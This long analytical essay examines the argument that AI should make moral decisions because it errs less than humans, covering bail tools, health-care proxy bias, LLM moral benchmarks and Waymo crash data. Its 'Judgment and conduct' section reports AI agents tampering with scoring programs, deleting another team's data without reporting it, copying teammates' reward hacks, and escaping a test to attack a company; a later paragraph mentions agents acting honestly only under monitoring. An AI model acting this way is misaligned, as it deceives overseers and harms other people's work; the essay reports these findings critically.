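# When the argument that AI will make fewer moral errors than humans breaks down

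## The argument that AI will make fewer moral errors

The argument from fewer errors holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should make morally weighty decisions because people often decide wrongly and AI systems will do so less often. The argument is comparative, so someone who makes it can think that machines are mediocre at ethics, as long as they think the people those machines would replace are worse.

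Proponents argue that driving software will cause fewer deaths than human drivers because it never gets drunk or drowsy. In hospital triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, they say software applies the same criteria at four in the morning as at noon, while a nurse at the end of a double shift may not. In bail and sentencing, they say a statistical model can estimate which defendants will commit another crime more accurately than an inattentive or prejudiced judge can. In war, they say robots would not rape or pillage. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces this last claim to the roboticist Ronald Arkin.

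A moral error here means a decision that is wrong by a stated moral standard. False predictions, broken rules and bad outcomes are different things. A judge who frees a defendant on good evidence has predicted falsely if the defendant then robs a shop, but may have done nothing wrong. With that definition in place, the argument has six premises:

1. One standard of moral error applies to humans and AI systems alike.
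2. Humans err often, and from causes that machines lack, such as fatigue, anger and prejudice.
3. AI systems err less on the cases that researchers have measured.
4. The measured cases represent the cases that the systems meet in use.
5. Total harm follows the error rate.
6. Replacing people costs nothing else of moral weight.

Therefore, AI should decide.

The short version of the argument states only premises 2 and 3, but it relies heavily on the others, which are easy to leave unsaid. Without a common standard, the error counts for AI and humans aren't comparable. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* questions whether there is an objective answer to whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. If there isn't one, a low error count partly depends on who decided which answers count as correct.

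If AI errs less on representative cases, the reason hardly matters. Premise 2's appeal to fatigue and anger matters because it leads people to expect an AI advantage where nobody has measured one. It supports that expectation only weakly, because a machine that lacks the human causes of error can have its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point early on, writing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that artificial minds might easily avoid some human biases yet make mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make". AI may not be free of prejudice either. An AI arbiter has no personal interests of the kind that corrupt officials, but, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) concedes, algorithmic bias makes such systems less impartial than many people expect.

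### Error rate and expected loss

The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong. Expected loss is the average harm per decision, calculated by multiplying the harm of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products: $L = \sum_i p_i h_i$. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that expected loss falls when the error rate falls.

Suppose nurses triage 10,000 patients and rate 100 of them wrongly, and each mistake does one unit of harm. Their error rate is 1%, and the expected loss is 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 units per patient. An AI system then rates 10,000 similar patients and makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 0.5%. Forty-nine of these mistakes do one unit of harm each, but the fiftieth does 200 units because the system sends home someone with a rare and deadly condition. The total harm is 49 + 200 = 249 units, so the expected loss is 0.0249 units per patient, about two and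 a half times the nurses' figure.

These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Expected loss equals the error rate times the average harm per error, so a system that halves the error rate reduces expected loss only if its errors are, on average, less than twice as bad. In the example, the AI system does less harm than the nurses only if its one large mistake does less than 51 units of harm. Testing may not reveal this mistake. If it occurs once in 10,000 patients, a trial with 1,000 patients will miss it about nine times out of ten, and the AI system will then appear better than the nurses.

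### Three strengths of the conclusion

"AI should decide" is the strong reading of a conclusion that people also hold in milder forms.

The mildest conclusion is that AI may advise. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. The operator still decides. Such advice needs much less support than the six premises provide. An adviser that errs more often than the operator can still be useful if it catches different mistakes and the operator can tell good advice from bad. Writers in the separate literature on AI as a moral assistant also prefer advice to delegation. For example, *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) sets out the view that people who let a machine choose for them might do the right thing more often, but their own moral abilities would not improve and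 could waste away.

A stronger conclusion is that AI may make decisions that people can check and overturn. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, defends a similar view for the governance of AI itself. He reads the existing research as mixed: algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail cases and can out-diagnose many doctors, but delegation has also replicated bias, invaded privacy and entrenched inequality. His model is the administrative agency, an expert body to which a legislature gives limited powers. Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical decision was correct, but they can check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered the whole record. Caputo would place similar demands on AI systems.

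The strongest conclusion is that AI should replace people, with nobody checking individual decisions. Only this version needs all six premises in their strongest form. *The Artificial Spectator*, a Cosmos Institute essay against deferring to AI, fairly states the reasoning that if a system reliably beats human deliberation on the measures that matter morally, refusing to defer to it starts to look like negligence.

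Many people accept that human moral judgment is flawed but don't want AI to replace it. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports on interviews about who should receive donated kidneys. Many participants recognised the flaws in human decisions and hoped that AI could reduce them, but most still wanted a human to make the final decision.

Whether people can review an automated decision depends on why it was automated. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers seven reasons for automating. When the reason is speed, as when a car must brake or swerve, he sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences can be, because no human has time to review the decision. When the reason is scale, people can review a sample. When the reason is to have a fixed policy that bribes can't change, letting people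 overrule the system removes much of the benefit.

Making fewer errors is one of several reasons to automate on Conitzer's list, and some of the others apply even when the machine is worse than a person. In one of his examples, a government health hotline uses AI to save money, although callers would do better with a trained person. That choice may be defensible, but evidence about human error doesn't support it.

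### The claim about present systems

Much of the philosophical debate belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines the ability to reason about right and wrong. A machine that does this without live human input is called an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined six reasons that people in the field give for building such agents. One is that machines would be morally better than humans because they would be impartial, unemotional, consistent and never tired. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few humans live as moral saints but that a robot could. In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich went further. He thought humans were genetically hardwired to be immoral and proposed that they leave the planet to machines.

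Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject these arguments. They argue that machines can be morally better only by some standard of moral truth, and that philosophers disagree about what that standard is and whether one exists. Consistency doesn't help if the machine is consistently wrong. Emotion may be a necessary part of moral judgment. Even if machines did reason better, people who left moral decisions to them could lose the skill of making those decisions, a skill many philosophers since Aristotle have considered part of a good life. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically, and think it is enough for machines to be safe.

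Formosa and Ryan give the main reply in *Making Moral Machines*. They point out that safety is not enough when a machine must choose whose safety comes first, as a robotic triage nurse would if there were not enough medicine for every patient. They defend agents that explicitly represent ethical considerations and act on them, and say these agents need not be conscious. Their simplest example is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the lane with fewer.

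To show that such a machine could do better than a person, Formosa and Ryan imagine a driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the car's occupant, and hitting a child. The driver acts on instinct, while the car's software has time to weigh the moral considerations. Weighing them is better than not weighing them, so the car can act better. Formosa and Ryan say that this argument does not depend on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths.

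Formosa and Ryan are right about realism. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins demand too much, because a hospital or a legislature can state a standard, and people can then count errors against it without settling what morality ultimately is. But the example of the head-counting car, which Formosa and Ryan themselves call simplistic, shows only a better procedure, and a better procedure with a crude rule can still produce worse decisions. Finding out whether the car does better than a driver's reflexes would require comparing the two over many crashes, which a thought experiment can't do.

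Formosa and Ryan respond to the worry about losing moral skill by arguing that it would be perverse to refuse better decision-makers just so that people can go on choosing badly. They add that people would still have plenty of chances to practise, in their relationships and in deciding how to live. Their conclusion is still modest. They would let AI act alone in emergency braking, where there is no time to ask anyone. They want it only to advise on choices such as whom to vote for, and they allow that a human may need to stay involved when a weapon is about to kill.

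The systems with measured records, such as bail algorithms, diagnostic software and driverless cars, mostly make predictions or control a vehicle, and do not represent ethical considerations at all. The agents that Formosa and Ryan defend would represent them, but the case for those agents rests largely on what they could do. A good result for a bail algorithm is therefore weak evidence about machine moral reasoning in general.

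### The claim about future systems

Other writers apply the argument to machines that don't exist yet. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, could do ethics better than human thinkers to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. That condition leaves open how much of ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. He added that everything would depend on the goals the superintelligence's designers gave it.

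People judge the same case differently when it is worded differently, fail to act on their own intentions and keep moral views after the evidence has shifted against them. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, the philosopher Shang Lu (2026) argues that a superintelligence would likely do better, since it could correct for such biases, work with many moral theories at once and audit a log of its own decisions. Lu denies that current language models reason morally, because they predict text and do not derive their own principles. The argument from fewer errors could survive that denial, since premise 3 is about wrong decisions and a system might make few of them without reasoning in Lu's sense. A more serious problem for the argument is Lu's worry that the ethics of a superintelligence might be incomprehensible to people, who would then have no way to tell a moral discovery from a moral error.

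The boldest recent version of this argument comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), whom the research organisation Forethought identifies as Matthew Adelstein. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, he argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, because it could exceed them in virtue, intellect and speed. He already finds AI models nicer and more reflective than people, and suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, though he thinks Claude is too incoherent for the job. He does not want the handover now, and first wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. He also wants them to have stable preferences that still respond to argument, to succeed at lower-stakes work such as running a company, and to spend a period advising people who still make the big decisions.

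In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. He gives AI perhaps a 60% chance of being able, in principle, to find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks it would probably get closer than humans even if it failed. These are one writer's estimates, and no one can measure the error rate of a future system, so premise 3 is a forecast in this version of the argument. Premise 4 becomes the assumption that good conduct in running a company predicts good conduct in running a country.

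Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, takes seriously the idea that greater intelligence brings better morals, but argues that a superintelligence could still have bad goals. The evidence Dung presents for the idea includes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence about AI, because those scientists shared most of their motives with other humans and an AI might not. The philosophers Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, write that for safety's sake we want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman", but this is a statement of what people need from such machines, not a prediction that the machines will meet that need.

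### Which premises the main objections attack

Two of the four main objections dispute premise 4, that the measured cases represent those met in use. One is distribution shift, in which the cases a system later meets differ from those on which developers built or tested it. The other is adversarial exploitation, in which someone chooses or alters cases to make the system err, so its average performance on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its performance on these.

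Correlated failure is an objection to premise 5, that total harm follows the error rate. Many decision-makers who share a model, data or a supplier can make errors at the same time, and a thousand errors on one day may do more harm than a thousand spread over a year.

The loss of diverse human judgment counts against premise 6, that nothing else of moral weight is lost when people are replaced. Cosmos Institute's essay gives another reason to doubt this premise, drawing on Adam Smith to argue that people become capable of moral judgment only by exercising it. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that someone whom a court sentences to life in prison, or whom an insurer denies a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a human being who grasps what is at stake. Her objection would apply even if human experts agreed with every decision the machine made,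 so a lower error rate doesn't resolve it.

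## What counts as a moral error

Premise 1 says that one standard of moral error applies to humans and AI systems alike. In practice, researchers who compare the two count whatever their records contain, such as crashes, rearrests and missed diagnoses. These counts often rise and fall with moral errors, but they can also be a very poor measure of them.

### Two drivers

A careful driver, sober and under the speed limit, passes a row of parked cars. A child runs out from behind a van, and the car kills her before the driver can brake. On another street a drunk driver speeds past a school as the children are leaving, and happens to hit nobody. The careful driver caused a terrible harm and did nothing wrong. The drunk driver did something seriously wrong and caused no harm. With two more drivers, all four of the things that people call errors come apart:

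| Case | False prediction | Harm | Broken rule | Moral wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful driver, expecting a clear road, kills a child | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A drunk driver, expecting to get home safely, does so | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A driver edges through a red light to let an ambulance pass | No | No | Yes | No |
| A driver ignores an injured cyclist where no law requires help, and someone else stops | No | No | No | Yes |

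Many people blame a reckless driver more if he kills someone, and many criminal codes set a harsher penalty. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this in the 1970s under the name moral luck. Someone who thinks the death makes the driver's conduct worse will count errors differently from someone who doesn't, even using the same police records.

Luck matters less across many cases. Over millions of trips, drunk drivers kill more children than sober drivers do, so a count of deaths is good evidence about which kind of driving is better, even though it can't show who did wrong in a particular crash. The count is good evidence only because bad driving causes visible harm at a steady rate. When a hospital fails to offer a sick patient extra help, there may be no visible event to count.

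Under a single standard, a machine can also have to do more than a person. Suppose the standard is to take reasonable care given what one can perceive. If a driverless car's sensors could have detected the child's feet under the van, the car made an error by not slowing down, while a human driver who couldn't have seen them did not. A person and a car with identical crash records could then have made different numbers of moral errors. Someone who cares only about how many children die can ignore this difference, but is then counting harm rather than moral errors.

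### A proxy label that hid a moral error

A proxy label is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. The best-documented case of a proxy hiding a moral error comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to pick out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used product gave patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Using medical records and insurance claims, they could compare each score with how ill the patient turned out to be and how much their care cost.

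The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White ones. The hospital automatically identified for the programme anyone above the 97th percentile of risk, and referred anyone above the 55th to a doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

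The software did not use race as an input, and it did its official job of predicting the next year's medical costs well. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of risk, those costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the hospital wanted to know who needed care, and the software predicted who would receive it. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers that poor patients face even when they have insurance, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors.

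How many errors the software made depends on the standard. It predicted costs accurately, with few errors, and those did not favour either race. But if the sickest patients should get help first, it erred every time it put a healthier patient ahead of a sicker one. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

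Predicting spending more accurately would not have helped, because the spending itself was unequal. Changing the prediction target did help, as the researchers found by training new models on the same data and changing nothing else. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the target was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Healthcare Dive reports that a simulation based on predicting health reduced the bias by 84%.

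Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, which makes the software, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. The objection is fair in principle, since doctors made many of the final choices, but at this hospital those choices corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those whom the researchers' model predicted to be sickest.

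Choosing cost made some sense, since the programme existed partly to save money and cost is easy to measure. But someone who compared the software with a panel of doctors, and scored both against actual cost, could have reported that the software made fewer errors without noticing the moral error.

### Two reasonable counts that conflict

Even with the right label, there is more than one way to count errors. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe denied this. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both had the facts right but were counting different things.

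ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they went on to reoffend. Among those who did not, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk by COMPAS. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe grouped defendants by rating instead, and found that about the same share of Black and White defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

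A defendant could reasonably care about both counts. Someone who would not have reoffended wants to know the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk, which is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. A judge interpreting a high-risk rating wants the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk, and the base rate $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend.

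These quantities constrain one another. Of all defendants, the fraction who reoffend and have a high-risk rating is $p(1-\text{FNR})$. For each of them there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people with a high-risk rating who don't reoffend. Dividing by the share of non-reoffenders, $1-p$, gives Chouldechova's relation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

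If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take two invented groups of 1,000 defendants with base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffenders rated low-risk | 150 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 150 | 90 |
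| Positive predictive value | 350 / 500 = 70% | 210 / 300 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 90 / 700 ≈ 13% |

A high-risk rating indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but among people who would never have reoffended, members of group A are more than twice as likely as members of group B to get one. If the rating adds a year to the sentence, these members of group A serve about two months more on average than their counterparts in group B.

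The designers could lower group A's false positive rate to match group B's, but only with a tradeoff. If a high-risk rating still meant a 70% chance of reoffending, the tool would have to miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%. If it still missed 30% of them, the rating would have to mean an 84% chance of reoffending in group A and a 70% chance in group B, which is the unequal treatment that Northpointe's measure is designed to detect.

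In the Florida data that ProPublica published, Chouldechova put the base rates at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones, so some imbalance was unavoidable. The same relation holds for any judge, human or software, who sorts people into two groups, so it would be unfair to fault COMPAS for failing to meet both standards if no human could meet them either. Better prediction eases the conflict, and perfect prediction would remove it, because the PPV would be 1 and nobody would be wrongly rated high-risk, but actual tools are far from perfect.

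Someone must also choose how much each kind of error matters. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Suppose one tool makes 150 false alarms and 150 misses, and another makes 300 false alarms and 120 misses. The first makes fewer errors, 300 against 420, and is still better if a miss counts 2.6 times as much as a false alarm, but the second is better if a miss counts 15 times as much.

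Comparisons between people and machines depend on a choice about which errors to tolerate, and few readers notice it. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, point out that a doctor reading an X-ray usually answers yes or no, while diagnostic software produces a degree of confidence. Someone has to decide how confident the software must be for its output to count as a yes. A lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, so the choice of threshold can change whether the doctor or the software does better in the comparison.

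### Tests of moral judgment in language models

Language models, unlike bail tools, can at least write as though they weigh moral considerations, so researchers have tried to test their moral judgment directly.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified moral Turing test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which American adults compared pairs of answers to moral questions, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without being told where they came from. The raters thought GPT-4's answers were better on almost every quality they were asked about, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. They were then told that a computer had written one answer in each pair and, like the judge in Alan Turing's original conversation test, had to tell the machine from the person. They picked out the computer's answer more often than chance, possibly because it seemed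 better. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

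It's hard to know how well these ratings measure correctness, and Dillion and colleagues were careful to put "perceived" in their title. The ratings have some value, because the considered reactions of many people are part of the evidence in ethics, and hiding the author removes prejudice against machines. But raters may approve of a fluent, tactful answer whether or not its advice is right. Approval is itself a proxy label, and models trained on human approval are likely to be especially good at getting it.

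*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a kind of error that such ratings would probably miss. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to several models and to samples of Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured doing nothing over acting. Unlike the human participants, most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. A model might say no when asked whether to do something, and no again when asked whether to refrain from doing it. The researchers traced these biases to the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

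A rater who reads only one answer can't see that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently. Such a reversal is also evidence of error that doesn't depend on any particular moral theory. If each dilemma is asked in two wordings and the model contradicts itself on one dilemma in five, at least one answer in ten is wrong by any standard that permits only one of the options.

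*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for the models. Zhu and Lazar reanalysed MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote marking schemes for 1,000 moral dilemmas, each listing the points that a good analysis should cover. Strong models had scored only about 60–75% against these schemes. Zhu and Lazar argued that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists while the models had written essays, and a good essay doesn't mention everything. When they asked the models to write marking schemes too, on a sample of 100 cases, those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points.

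They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After they used models to rewrite those criteria, the average score of the models' original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This shows that the earlier pessimism rested partly on a badly built test, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points, which seems more likely to mean that listing considerations is easy than that moral insight takes very little capability. Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' schemes contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers', but by their breakdown, about four fifths of the surplus concerned framing, practical wisdom and humility about one's knowledge. The philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences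 and harm. Language models also did nearly all the judging and rewriting.

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations a model lists. They also say that nobody can tell whether a given score is above or below human level unless humans do the same analysis. The missing human score is the problem for the argument that AI will make fewer moral errors, which depends on comparing how often AI and humans decide wrongly. MoReBench instead measures how well a model covers the relevant points.

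### Judgment and conduct

People often know what is right and do something else, and so do AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its measures is the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the high end of the range, with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

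Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models may not mean much. The gap between them and the worst is far too large to be due to chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

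The models in Zhu and Lazar's study all scored within eight points of one another once the criteria were rewritten, while cheating rates in the other test varied nearly eightyfold. The two tests covered different models, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a score that barely differs between a small model and a frontier one is unlikely to predict which agent will delete another team's work.

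A model's conduct also depends on its setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw the cheat accepted cheated too. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A rate like 0.8% therefore describes a model's behavior in Gray Swan's scenarios, and the same model could behave much worse alongside agents that cheat.

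Gaming a test is a moral error, although often a small one, by the standard that an agent should honestly do the task it was given. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings, and there is some evidence for this. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. But Gray Swan's measure compares models with one another and has no human baseline. Plenty of people cut corners at work, and we don't know how often they would do so in these 25 scenarios.

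### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that acting well involves acting for the right reasons, which a machine can't do. They would still object to a machine that passed every test of judgment and conduct. It may pick the target that a conscientious soldier would have picked, but its reason wouldn't be that the alternative is unjust.

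Their argument relies on a human example. A racist joins a just war so that he can kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He kills only enemy fighters whom the laws of war allow him to kill, so he acts exactly as a decent soldier would. Most people still find something wrong with what he does, and would rather send the decent soldier. If reasons matter even when the actions are identical, then a machine that never acts wrongly could still lack something that matters morally. This worry is separate from the question of who is responsible for a wrongful killing.

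The obvious reply is that victims care about outcomes. A villager would rather face a weapon that wrongly kills one civilian in a thousand strikes than well-meaning soldiers who wrongly kill ten in the same number, and it would be odd to tell her that the soldiers' better motives make up for the nine extra deaths. The racist soldier is also a misleading comparison, because he has bad reasons and a machine may have none. A smoke alarm has no reasons either, and people don't object to it on that ground.

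The reply is convincing for crashes and triage, where what matters to the person affected is almost entirely whether they live. It is less convincing for punishment. Someone who goes to prison because the judge hates his race suffers a wrong that he wouldn't if the judge had imposed the same sentence because of the evidence. He cares about the reason as well as the number of years. Susienka's claim that such a person deserves a decision from someone who grasps what is at stake is strongest here.

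Reasons also matter because they help predict behavior. The racist soldier behaves well only while his orders happen to fit his hatred, and a commander who knew his motives would not trust him with prisoners. Similarly, an agent that does honest work only because it expects monitoring will behave differently when the monitoring stops. A villager who judges by outcomes should care about reasons too, because her safety depends on behavior in situations nobody has tested yet.

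None of this by itself settles whether premise 1 is true. If the stated standard requires right reasons, and machines can't have them, then every machine decision is a moral error by definition and there is nothing left to measure. It's more useful to count errors by what the decision-maker does, and to treat the absence of moral reasons as a possible drawback under premise 6, where people can weigh it against lives saved.

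### When moral views differ

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. They use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, says the bystander should act in both versions. A follower of Kant says that pushing the man is forbidden because it uses him as a mere means. Marking one answer as correct in a benchmark therefore favors one moral theory, and usually also assumes that there is an objective answer. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to speak of values, because that forces people to ask whose values they are.

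Real disputes are often less tidy than that. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with twenty members of the American public about kidney allocation. They gave different weights to the same facts about patients and combined them in different ways. Four changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. Any answer key built from such interviews would mark some thoughtful people wrong, and might mark a person wrong for contradicting an answer they gave earlier in the same interview.

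So the strong form of premise 1, that everyone can score humans and machines by a single standard, is false or at least unavailable. In a weaker form that survives, an institution states its own standard and applies it to both. For the standard to be usable, the institution has to specify what counts as a bad result, how much worse one kind of error is than another, and whether differences between groups matter in themselves. It should do this before anyone counts errors, because both sides could claim afterwards that the COMPAS figures supported them. The finding is then that AI makes fewer errors by this standard, and someone who rejects the standard for good reason has no reason to accept the conclusion.

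Sometimes the choice of standard hardly matters. If a tool produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than judges do, in every group, then it does better however one weighs the two kinds of error. Someone could still prefer the judges, but only by caring more about the gap between groups than about how anyone fares. Road safety is closer than sentencing to a case where the standard hardly matters. Consequentialists and Kantians disagree about whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five, but they agree that a car should not run over a child because its driver was looking at a phone.

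## The average advantage in driverless cars

The best evidence for premise 3, that AI systems err less on the cases researchers have measured, comes from driving, and most of it comes from Waymo. The company began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It estimates a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, with about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

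A robotaxi could in principle protect its passengers at the expense of everyone else, but Waymo's figures for injury crashes show large gains for people outside the car too:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
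| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The gain is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a careful car can do little about the driver behind it.

These are Waymo's own figures, but the company also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can redo the calculations. It is harder to determine where the figures in the "expected of human drivers" column come from.

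### How Waymo builds the human baseline

Waymo's researchers estimate how often people would have crashed over the same miles, using police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates. They count only passenger vehicles on surface streets and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. This makes the comparison fairer, but the result applies only to surface streets. The weather may also differ. Waymo's service did not run in thick fog or heavy rain during the 7.1 million miles covered by an early company study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023). People do drive in such weather, and their crashes in it raise the human rate.

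Next, the researchers reweight the human rate by location. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 75% of its driving downtown and has 3 crashes per million miles looks slightly worse than the human average, but people driving in the same places would have 5, so its crash rate is 40% lower than theirs. The adjustment covers place but not time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving then than people do, the human baseline is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. If Waymo does less, the comparison overstates it.

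Finally, they correct for unreported crashes. Robotaxi companies must report nearly every crash, while people fail to report about 32% of the crashes that injure someone. Waymo therefore raises the human rate of injury crashes by nearly half, from 1.92 to 2.80 per million miles in the study by Kusano and colleagues. The 32% is a national estimate, so if people in Waymo's cities report more of their crashes than other Americans do, the correction overstates their rate of injury crashes. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would still be about 74%, down from 82%. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and Waymo makes no such correction for those.

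Two other features of the count favour Waymo. Its cars often travel with nobody inside to be hurt, although this can't explain the results for airbags or pedestrians. The count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes such a crash from October 2025. A Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways drove onto a freeway by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police records also omit human-driven cars that nothing touched, so the comparison is fair only if people and robotaxis cause such crashes about equally often.

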